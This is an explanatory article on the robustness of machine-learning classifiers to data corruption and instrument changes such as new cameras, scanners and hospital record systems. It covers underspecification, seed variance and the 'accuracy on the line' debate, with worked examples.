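# Robustness to data corruption and changes of measuring instrument: what held-out accuracy does not show

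## What held-out accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A machine-learning classifier learns from recordings such as photographs, scans or sensor readings. Recordings of the same thing can differ because instruments vary, age and get replaced, and because noise, blur and compression damage the files. A classifier is robust to such changes if it keeps giving correct answers while the things recorded stay the same. Developers mostly judge classifiers by held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples that they set aside at random before training. A classifier can have very high held-out accuracy and still have poor robustness.

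Developers might train a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, using photographs from four types of camera. In the standard test, they set some of these photographs aside at random before training, and the model does well on them. If a clinic then buys a fifth type of camera, the patients' eyes and the disease are the same, but the test included no photographs from that camera. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a similar experiment at Google, in which performance on the new camera type varied more between training runs than the standard test results suggested it would.

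### What the test promises

Write X for an input (the photograph) and Y for its correct label. A predictor f is a function that takes X and returns a guess at Y. The training distribution P is the population of pairs (X, Y) from which the training data came: in the example, photographs of certain patients by four kinds of camera, in whatever proportions the developers happened to receive them. A loss function puts a price on each guess, and the simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected risk of f is the average price over the whole population:

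R_P(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

With the simple loss, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

We can't compute R_P(f) directly because we don't have the whole population, so we estimate it with a held-out test. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Generalization in Classification* treats this as estimating a mean from a sample, so the usual error bars apply. For an accuracy a measured on n examples, the standard error is the square root of a(1 − a)/n. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, it is only about 0.2 percentage points.

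According to lecture slides from ISTA, an Austrian research institute, the test-set estimate of R_P(f) is correct on average and approaches R_P(f) as the test set grows. This holds if the test examples are independent draws from P and the developers chose f independently of them. Developers break the second condition when they repeatedly use one test set to choose between models. For this reason, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, advise against reusing test data during development.

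A properly run test estimates a model's average performance on future data from the same distribution. That average can hide poor performance on a small part of the data. If one of the four cameras supplies 2% of the photographs, the model can get half of that camera's photographs wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. More elaborate statistical methods have similar limits. The method in *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses extra labelled data to decide which images a classifier may answer on, and it puts an upper bound on the error rate among those answers. The bound applies to the rate across the population rather than to individual images, and it does not hold under arbitrary changes in the distribution.

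The restriction to P matters more, because the fifth camera brings a different distribution, Q, with its own risk R_Q(f). Photographs that never occur under P have no weight in R_P(f), so how a model handles them does not affect its held-out score. This makes underspecification possible, in which many models tie on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. A bigger test set from the old cameras only makes the estimate of R_P(f) more precise. Castro and colleagues note that, without assumptions about how Q differs from P, performance on Q can be arbitrarily bad.

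### The object and the recording

A useful assumption comes from Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. They write

X = m_E(L).

L stands for the underlying scene or specimen, E for the environment that records it, and m_E for the process that turns L into data. In the clinic, L is the patient's eye, E is the camera with its lens, flash and settings, and X is the image file. E can also include software. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) counts software updates among the disturbances to medical imaging systems. m_E is also better treated as noisy. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, defines a measurement mechanism as the full distribution of readings given the quantity measured and the conditions. Under that definition, a sensor that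 becomes noisier has changed even if its average reading stays the same.

An instrument shift is a change in m_E while L and Y keep the same joint distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a simple example, a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit in the software that calculates the surrounding temperature. A mild day that used to be recorded as 20 is now recorded as 68. The weather is the same, but a given number now means something different, since 40 is a hot day in Celsius and a cold one in Fahrenheit. An instrument shift can therefore change the relation between X and Y even though the relation between L and Y stays the same.

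Other things may change between the laboratory and the clinic, and Castro and colleagues sort them with a similar device, an unobserved anatomy behind the image. Their categories, put in terms of L, are these:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example in the retinal clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument (their "acquisition shift") | How L becomes X | A new camera |
| Population | The mix of L | Older patients |
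| Prevalence | How often each label occurs | A specialist clinic with more disease |
| Annotation | Which label a given image receives | A different grading scale |

They have a fifth, manifestation shift, for a disease that shows itself differently in the anatomy of the new patients.

Although nobody observes L, including it lets us distinguish a new scanner from a disease that looks different in a new population. With only X and Y, both are simply changes in the distribution of images given the label, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes both as "conditional shift". They differ in how readily they can be corrected. Castro and colleagues list standard ways to reduce scanner differences, such as normalising image intensities, but see no way to correct a change in how the disease manifests without strong assumptions about that change.

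A change in prevalence needs yet another correction. Suppose some appearance of the retina is three times as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, Bayes' rule gives an eye with that appearance a 43% chance of being diseased. Where 5% have it, the chance is 14%. The images for each label look the same as before, so rescaling the model's output probabilities is enough. But if the outputs fell because a new camera takes darker pictures, the same rescaling would wrongly assume that fewer patients have the disease. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that a change in image characteristics can affect a model's outputs much as a change in prevalence does, and that the wrong correction can severely damage the model.

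Sometimes we can't tell from the data whether the quantity being measured has changed or the instrument has. In an example of Choi's, a sensor reads twice the pollutant level plus random noise. Suppose the level and the readings both used to average 0, and the readings now average 2 with the same spread. If the sensor is stable, the average pollutant level has risen by 1. If the sensor has picked up a constant offset of 2, the pollutant level hasn't changed. The readings look the same in both cases. Choi assumes a stable sensor in order to infer the change in pollution, but says this assumption needs justification from outside the data, because sensors age and people recalibrate them.

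Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how inaccurate a performance estimate becomes when it assumes the wrong kind of shift. Their model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can drop because customers listen less, or because a fault in the data pipeline fills in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The fault is a kind of instrument shift, since it changes how listening is recorded. They estimated the model's current F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations found with the share of alarms that were right) with one method that assumes a change in the population and another that assumes a change in the recording. When customers did listen less, the population method was off by 0.01 and the recording method by 0.41. With the pipeline fault,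 the errors were 0.16 and 0.05 respectively. Assuming that nothing had changed gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09 in the two cases, so the mismatched method was less accurate than making no adjustment both times.

When a model moves to a new site, the equipment, the patient population and the prevalence of disease tend to change together. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate-cancer model that is trained mostly on young patients scanned in a high-field MRI scanner, then used on older patients scanned in ordinary ones. A model whose data mix age and scanner in this way may learn to predict cancer from image quality. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, so the raw drop in performance between those sites doesn't show how much the equipment contributed.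 Common public tests have the same problem. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists scanner, prevalence and population as all changing at once in its chest X-ray and retinal comparisons.

### Why a pure instrument shift is repairable

A neural-network classifier works in two stages. A feature extractor g turns the input X into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a common image network). A final classifier h turns the embedding into a prediction, so the full classifier is f(X) = h(g(X)).

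Let s be the old instrument and t the new one. The old extractor has learnt to pull what matters about L out of m_s(L), and on m_t(L) it may produce numbers that h has never had to interpret. Eastwood and colleagues propose to leave h alone and find a new extractor g_t such that, for every specimen,

g_t(m_t(L)) = g_s(m_s(L)).

If that holds, h receives the same embedding as before and returns the same prediction. If the joint distribution of L and Y is also unchanged, the risk on the new instrument equals the old risk. The model does not need to learn anything new about the disease. In the temperature example, g_t subtracts 32, multiplies by 5/9 and passes the result to the old extractor.

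The equation can fail. If the new camera blurs away the tiny lesions that indicate early disease, two eyes that gave different embeddings before may now produce identical image files, and no extractor can give identical files different embeddings. Eastwood and colleagues in effect define "measurement shift" as a shift that can be corrected by restoring the old features. Such shifts generally come from a change in the measurement system, but not every new instrument causes one, and some, such as a change in lighting, involve no new device. They also exclude cases where the old features were poor to begin with. In one popular benchmark, the class "person" contains only two computer-generated people, and models tend to learn the peculiarities of those two figures, so restoring these features for real photographs would not help. Finding g_t without labels, or without measuring the same specimen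 on both instruments, is a further problem, and their algorithm for it is one of the methods of correction after training.

### Corruption compared with a new instrument

Corruption damages an input without changing its correct label. It alters an existing recording, so the model receives T(m_s(L)), where T might be pixelation or added noise. A new instrument records the object again, so the model receives m_t(L). The two changes are equivalent when the new instrument's output is a degraded version of the old one's, as when a new camera differs only in having a less sharp lens.

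Data corruption and changes of instrument often don't coincide. A new camera may have a wider field of view or finer resolution, and processing the old files can't supply detail that the old camera didn't capture. Several properties usually change together, too. Corruption can occur without any change of device, for instance when a patient moves or a network compresses the file. It is also easier to test. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that D'Amour and Heller used, applies common corruptions to the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, so every corrupted picture has a clean original and a known label. To test how a new camera changes the image of a particular eye, someone has to photograph that eye again.

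### Scores other than accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases the model classifies correctly, and it depends on where the developers put the threshold between "disease" and "no disease". The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. For example, 3 diseased and 4 healthy eyes form 12 such pairs, and if the diseased eye has the higher score in 11 of them, the AUC is 0.92. Halving every score does not change the AUC, because the order stays the same. But if scores range from 0 to 1, a clinic that refers patients who score above 0.5 would then refer nobody. A new camera that lowers all scores can cause this kind of harm without changing the AUC.

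A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among eyes that a calibrated model gives an 80% chance of disease, about 80% have it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that a change in prevalence particularly harms calibration. In the example with 43% and 14%, the ranking of the eyes, and therefore the AUC, could stay the same.

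Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gets 54 of 60 right at 90% confidence, a gap of zero, and 20 of 40 right at 70% confidence, a gap of 20 points. Its ECE is 0.4 × 20, or 8 points. Eastwood and colleagues report that a model sorting small photographs into ten classes had 95.3% accuracy and an ECE of 2.4 points on clean images. On corrupted versions, its accuracy fell to 57.8% and its ECE rose to 28.2 points, so its confidence had also become a poor guide to its errors. A tumour classifier with 99.3% accuracy on microscope slides from its home hospital averaged 55.8% on slides from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Guessing would give about 50%.

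Comparing embeddings can detect changes in the data that comparing predictions misses. With 250 mammography exams, Roschewitz and colleagues detected only 25% of scanner changes by comparing the distributions of the model's outputs, but at least 80% by comparing embeddings from trained networks.

Each of these scores compares one model with the labels, so two models can both score well without being interchangeable. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two simple models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. On data from a later period, the models had similar errors and similar calibration, and they deteriorated at a similar rate when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. Their predictions still differed from each other by an amount that varied systematically with the temperature.

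## Why models with equal accuracy can differ in robustness

Underspecification arises because many different models can usually fit the same training data equally well. This is known as the Rashomon effect, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces the observation to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) used this observation to explain why models that pass their tests can fail in use. They call the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline, and a pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models with equal held-out accuracy. Developers tend to treat these models as interchangeable, but anything else they want from a model, such as steady performance on a new camera, may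 depend on arbitrary choices. D'Amour and Heller's examples include the hardware and the random seed, which sets a training run's starting weights and the order in which it goes through the data.

### An example with two features

Suppose a model judges each eye by two features, shape and texture. In the training data both always equal the label, which is +1 for a diseased eye and −1 for a healthy one. The model computes

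score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × texture, with w₁ + w₂ = 1,

and predicts disease if the score is positive. On the old camera the score is always (w₁ + w₂) × label, which is simply the label. Every choice of weights therefore gives the same score on every image. A larger held-out test can't tell the models apart, and neither can AUC or calibration.

Now a new camera subtracts 1.5 from texture. Every score falls by 1.5 × w₂:

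| Weights (shape, texture) | Diseased eye, old camera | Diseased eye, new camera | Healthy eye, old camera | Healthy eye, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.7 | −1 | −1.3 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | −2.2 |

The model that relies on shape still gets every case right. The model that relies on texture now calls every diseased eye healthy, as does any model with w₂ above two thirds. (Its AUC is still perfect.)

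The starting weights determine which of the two pairs of weights a training run ends with. Training typically starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that reduces the error. Because shape and texture are always equal in the training data, both weights get the same adjustment every time, and the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.1) ends at (0.8, 0.2), while one that starts at (−0.1, 0.5) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The seed sets the starting weights, so in this example it also determines whether the model works on the new camera.

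D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between training and deployment, in which a model can get the best held-out score only by relying on a feature that becomes misleading in deployment. The example becomes such a conflict if both cameras get shape wrong in 5% of images and the new camera subtracts 2 from texture. A model can then reach 100% held-out accuracy only if it gives texture the larger weight, so that texture determines the answer whenever the two features disagree. But on the new camera the texture value of a diseased eye is −1, so all of these models call every diseased eye healthy. The weights (0.8, 0.2) give 95% accuracy on both cameras, but a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score would reject them.

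When a pipeline is underspecified, developers can demand robustness without giving up any held-out accuracy, because some of the equally accurate models are already robust. In a structural conflict, they have to give up some accuracy (5 percentage points in the example). Retraining with new seeds can help show which problem they have. If the runs all fail in much the same way, a structural conflict is more likely, and if the results vary widely, the pipeline is underspecified.

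### A model with random features

Real images rarely contain two features that agree perfectly, so D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a model somewhat closer to a neural network. It turns each input into many random features. The seed fixes these features, and training sets only their weights.

Two random-feature models can be trained on the same data with independently drawn features. If there are many features and many training examples, the models have almost the same held-out error, because the random differences between individual features average out. But when the average input shifts in the direction that harms the first model most, the first model's error rises much more than the second's. The directions in which each model is fragile depend on the random seed used to draw its features.

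This proves that equally accurate models can have different weaknesses. But the proof uses a shift chosen to exploit one particular model, and ordinary changes, such as a new camera, aren't chosen that way. Experiments are needed to find out whether they expose such weaknesses too.

### Fifty runs of one pipeline

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. According to the 2020 preprint of their paper, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On severely pixelated copies of those images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. The limited number of test images can't explain this spread, because with 50,000 images an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of only about 0.2 points. If accuracy on the pixelated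 images is normally distributed across models, about one model in twenty would score below 15% or above 24.4%, and accuracy on clean images would be little help in predicting which ones.

The runs also differed in which corruptions they handled well. D'Amour and Heller plotted each run's accuracy on images with pixelation, reduced contrast, motion blur or changed brightness, and a run's accuracy on one corruption did not reliably predict its accuracy on the others. A run chosen for its accuracy on pixelated images may therefore still do poorly on blurred ones.

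They repeated the experiment with 30 models from BiT, a family of larger networks. These models had first learned from 300 million images, and the seed varied only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. The pattern was similar, so sharing the same, much broader pretraining did not remove the effect. Both sets of models date from 2020 and are old by the standards of 2026.

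The team's experiment with retinal cameras comes closer to an instrument shift. The AUCs of ten models, which again differed only in the seed, varied more on the new camera (287 examples) than on the standard test set (3,712 examples). A smaller test set should produce some extra variation, but a statistical test that allows for this gave z = 2.47, a difference that chance alone would produce about 7 times in 1,000. Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

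Ten models and one camera are enough to show that the effect can occur with a real instrument. They give only a rough idea of its size, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs could easily be 30% too high or 45% too low. They also don't show how often a new camera has this effect.

The team's evidence from dermatology is weaker. They tested whether accuracy on different skin types varied with the seed more than expected. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) accept the retinal result but point out that the four skin-type tests had p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03, with no correction for running four tests. If the seed made no extra difference, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time.

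### Newer results

The random seed still affects accuracy on corrupted images in results from 2026. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports eight runs of a method for making image classifiers more robust to corruption, using ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images ranged only from 68.2% to 68.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. The runs with the lowest and highest ImageNet-C accuracy had the same clean accuracy, 68.5%.

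The standard deviation across seeds is about seven times as large on corrupted images as on clean ones (1.0 points against 0.14), though without one unusually robust run the figure for corrupted images would be 0.5. The paper calls this variance minimal, and it is small compared with the 33 points that the average run loses on corrupted images. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 32.9% on ImageNet-C, so the method's gain was anywhere from 1.3 to 4.7 points, depending on the seed.

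For some current models, the choice of seed barely changes the results. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models to read chest X-rays, using three new seeds for each, and averaged the AUC over five tests. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.001 or less for X-WIN and RadJEPA, 0.006 for I-JEPA and 0.014 for CheXWorld. CheXWorld and RadJEPA had both scored 0.616 with the original seed, but over the three new seeds CheXWorld averaged only 0.579, while RadJEPA stayed close to 0.616. Three seeds give a very rough estimate of the spread, but the contrast suggests that developers need to measure it for their own pipeline instead of relying on a figure from another.

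The same problem affects claims that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification had more than a 5% chance of claiming an improvement that wasn't real. That estimate left out the variation between seeds. In the paper's simulations, including this variation increases the evidence needed to show that one model outperforms another.

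The largest differences between seeds are in certified robustness, a stricter kind of robustness. An input is certified if a proof shows that no change below a set size can alter the model's prediction. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points over ten seeds, with 83 points between the best and worst. It compares this with an earlier experiment by Picard, in which the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds and a range of 0.5. These figures don't tell us how much results would vary with a new camera, because a certificate covers the worst possible small change, while a new camera makes one particular and often larger change.

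Training several models and keeping the one with the best held-out accuracy gains almost nothing, but keeping the most robust one may help considerably. The paper cites work by Jordan, who found that seeds with higher accuracy on one test set did no better on average on a second one (the correlation was 3.1%), so most of the differences in accuracy between seeds were luck. For certified robustness, the corresponding correlations were 96.3% and 45.5%, depending on the dataset, so a robust run tended to stay robust on new data.

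### The evidence that accuracy predicts robustness

The main contrary evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on a held-out test and on one or more shifted datasets, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a line, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line".

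The table gives R² for selected shifts. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 would mean that held-out accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a new set of photographs collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to a new set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
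| CIFAR-10 to the same images with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| Wildlife photographs to new camera traps, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs to new camera traps, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides to a new hospital | 0.40 |

Models still lose accuracy on the shifted data, but where R² is high they lose a predictable amount. In those cases, changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved the model along the line and rarely off it. If a new camera caused this kind of shift, a developer could simply choose the model with the best held-out accuracy.

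The results at the bottom of the table are less encouraging, and they include the shifts that most resemble a change of instrument. The tissue slides come from Camelyon17, where the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The hospitals differ largely in how they stain and image the tissue. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. When Miller and colleagues averaged ten seeds for each kind of model, R² was still only 0.39, so differences between seeds can't explain all of the variation, and the choice of architecture must matter too.

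Some of the scatter may come from the test set. The new hospital supplied more than 85,000 image patches, but they came from only ten slides. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that filling a test set with altered copies of a few images made the points scatter much more widely.

A badly constructed held-out test can weaken the relationship, as happened with the wildlife photographs. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, and an early version of the dataset assigned each camera's images to training or testing at random, so the held-out test contained near-copies of many training images. Fine-tuned models all scored well on it but differed widely on new cameras, so the plotted points formed a nearly vertical line. The R² values in the table come from a later version, which separates the images by date.

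### How both findings can hold

R² depends on how different the models are. The models on these plots range from very poor to very good, which makes the variation between seeds look tiny. Suppose shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models along a line, and seeds scatter the models around that line by 2.4 points, as in the pixelation experiment. R² would still be about 0.986. But a developer choosing between 50 runs of one pipeline has 50 models with the same held-out accuracy, so the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for all of them.

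Miller and colleagues see no clear contradiction between their results and those of D'Amour and colleagues. They also find that models with similar held-out accuracy can differ substantially on some ImageNet-C corruptions, although on others the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images is fairly close to linear.

They also offer a simple theory of when the line should appear. Suppose each class of inputs forms a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with spread σ, and the model is a linear classifier with weights θ. The shift multiplies the distance between the two class centres by α and the spread by γ. It also pushes the two centres by an amount β in opposite directions along some direction Δ. Then

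Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a standard rescaling of accuracy that turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The first term on the right is the line, and it has the same value for all models with equal held-out accuracy. The second term depends on the angle between the model's weights and the direction of the shift, so it can differ between these models.

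A random Δ in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given model's weights, so the second term is close to zero. With the values from one of the paper's simulations (α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ ≈ 0.03 and d = 100,000), a model with 95% held-out accuracy would get 87.5% after the shift, give or take a point. But the second term grows quickly if the shift aligns even slightly with the weights. If the cosine between them were −0.03, the same model would get 75%.

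This helps explain why the two groups' theoretical results look so different. In the random-feature analysis, the shift is aimed at one model, which makes the second term large. In the shape and texture example, the new camera's entire effect falls on one of only two dimensions. A real camera tends to change the colour, sharpness and noise of every image in the same way, so the shift it causes isn't in a random direction, even though it isn't aimed at any model. Models may differ in how much they rely on those properties, so it is less safe to assume the line holds for a new camera than for a fresh set of photographs collected as before.

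The theory also suggests why Gaussian noise weakens the linear relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, whereas this noise is equally strong in all of them. A model can rely on a direction in which clean images hardly vary and still lose no held-out accuracy, but the noise then obscures the signal it relies on. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise that varied in the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 images, and the R² of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

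### Objections to the line

More recent papers question whether the line is as general as it looks. Many of them concern spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line appears on many popular benchmarks because their shifted test sets leave harmful patterns like this intact. A model that relies on the grass stays accurate if the cows in the new photographs also stand on grass. On this view, a clean line may reflect the choice of test data more than the models.

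Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method that searches shifted test sets for groups of similar examples on which the correlation between models' accuracy on the original and shifted data doesn't hold. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, which isn't surprising for a method designed to look for them. But the result does mean that the correlation can be strong over a whole test set yet weak for an identifiable kind of image. The photographs from one camera could be such a group.

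Higher held-out accuracy sometimes goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on several real datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify noisy training data combined with features unrelated to the label as one possible cause. An inverse relationship is worse for a developer than a tie in held-out accuracy because, as Teney and colleagues point out, selecting models by held-out performance in such a case will necessarily miss the most robust ones.

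Among language models, too, those that perform better on familiar data usually perform better on unfamiliar data. Scores on two shifted tests can therefore correlate just because some models are better overall. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes removing this effect statistically before asking whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another. That is the relevant question when candidate models have equal held-out accuracy, because general quality then no longer separates them.

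A developer in that situation needs a test on which the candidate models give different outputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* works out the smallest stress test (an evaluation on inputs chosen to check one required behaviour) that can decide between two models. For the two sets of weights in the shape and texture example, one photograph of a diseased eye from the new camera would be enough.

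## Listing what can change between the object and the model

Developers need to know what might change before they can design a stress test. They can start by following the data from the object to the model and noting every point where something could change.

### From the scene to the pixels

A digital photograph goes through many steps, most of them inside the camera. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual order, which varies a little between cameras.

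The **light** on the object can change. A dimmer lamp lowers the pixel values, a lamp of a different colour changes the balance between red, green and blue, and moving the lamp moves the shadows.

**Lens.** A wider aperture lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus, as Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. Less light reaches the edges of the sensor than the centre. Manufacturers calibrate a correction for this, and if the correction is wrong, the corners come out too dark or too bright.

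Zoom and distance determine how many pixels the object covers, which can greatly affect accuracy. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed 20 printed images with one camera under the same lights, varying only print size and zoom. With automatic exposure, the average accuracy of 12 classifier set-ups was 54% for small prints without zoom and 88% for large prints with zoom. Twenty images give only a rough estimate of the difference, but it is large.

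**Exposure.** A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. If too much light arrives, pixels in the brightest areas all reach their maximum value and appear white, and later processing of that file cannot recover the lost detail.

**Sensor noise and gain.** Light arrives as separate photons, so even a perfect sensor gives noisy readings. A pixel that receives 100 photons on average is typically off by about 10, or 10%. With 10,000 photons, the typical error is 100, or 1%. In dim light the camera multiplies the signal by a gain, set by the ISO setting, which brightens the image but also amplifies the noise. Phones have small sensors that collect little light, so many take several frames and merge them. Averaging four frames of a still scene halves the noise.

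**Colour.** Each pixel on a typical sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are estimates. The filters also differ between sensor models.

The camera then corrects for the colour of the light, a step called white balance. It estimates how strongly the light registers in each colour channel and divides the channel's values by that estimate. If the estimate for red is half what it should be, every red value in the image is twice what it should be.

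The camera then adjusts the picture to make it more attractive. Manufacturers can tune the same processing chip differently, and some sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. A tone curve also compresses the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels into the final image's 256 or 1,024 levels.

**Noise reduction and sharpening.** Noise reduction smooths the image and can erase fine detail. Sharpening compensates for blur from the lens and from the colour estimation, as *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes, but it can overshoot at edges. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, give a common formula:

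sharpened image = α × image + (1 − α) × blurred image.

In a row of pixels with values 100, 100, 200, 200, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours turns the middle two into about 133 and 167. Sharpening with α = 2 gives 67 and 233, so the step at the edge grows from 100 to 166. With α = 4 the results are 0 and 300, and an 8-bit file stores the 300 as 255, the largest value it can hold.

**Resizing.** Most classifiers need images of a fixed size, and software can calculate the resized image's pixels in several ways. Suppose software halves the width of an image made of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. The result is all black or all white if the software keeps every second pixel, but grey if it averages neighbouring pixels. According to *SysNoise* (2023), results can differ even between software packages that use the same resizing method.

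**Compression and decoding.** JPEG compression discards some detail to make files smaller. It often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, such as one colour value for each block of four pixels. Software must decode the file before a model can use it. *SysNoise* found that common software libraries decode the same file to slightly different pixel values, because some use a faster approximation. Accuracy dropped when a model ran with a different decoder from the one used in training. Developers can cause this change without noticing, after the image has been captured.

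### Slides, sensors and hospital records

To prepare a microscope slide, a laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin, cuts it into thin sections and usually stains these with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that freezing and formalin leave different artefacts, and that the colours depend on the stain's recipe and how long the tissue stays in it. Slide scanners also differ in optics, resolution, compression and the vendor's image-processing software, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Changing the stain supplier can therefore cause an instrument shift even if the laboratory keeps its scanner.

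Microphones differ in how strongly they respond to each frequency, so two of them can record the same voice with a different balance of bass and treble. Chemical sensors drift as their surfaces age or pick up contaminants, so the same concentration of a gas can give a different reading a few months later.

Sometimes the record system changes. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital that replaced its record system in 2008. The public version hides the dates of treatment, so researchers normally split the patients at random, but Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the years.

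The old system stored heart rate under code 211, and the new one stored it under code 220045. The simplest models in the experiment treated each code as a separate input. After the switch, input 211 was empty for every patient, as if the nurses had stopped measuring it, and the models had no training data for input 220045. The same thing happened to the other measurements.

The models used data from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. With a random split, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.82. The training and test data both contained records from the two systems, so this score did not reflect the effect of changing systems. Nestor and colleagues also tested the model on each year separately, after retraining it on all earlier records. Its AUC averaged 0.76, and in the worst year it was 0.29 lower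 than in the first test year. Most models did not recover quickly, even once their training data included records from the new system.

Clinical experts then sorted the 181 codes for laboratory tests and vital signs into 68 groups, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. This greatly reduced the largest fall in AUC:

| Model | Separate codes | Grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
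| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that handles missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

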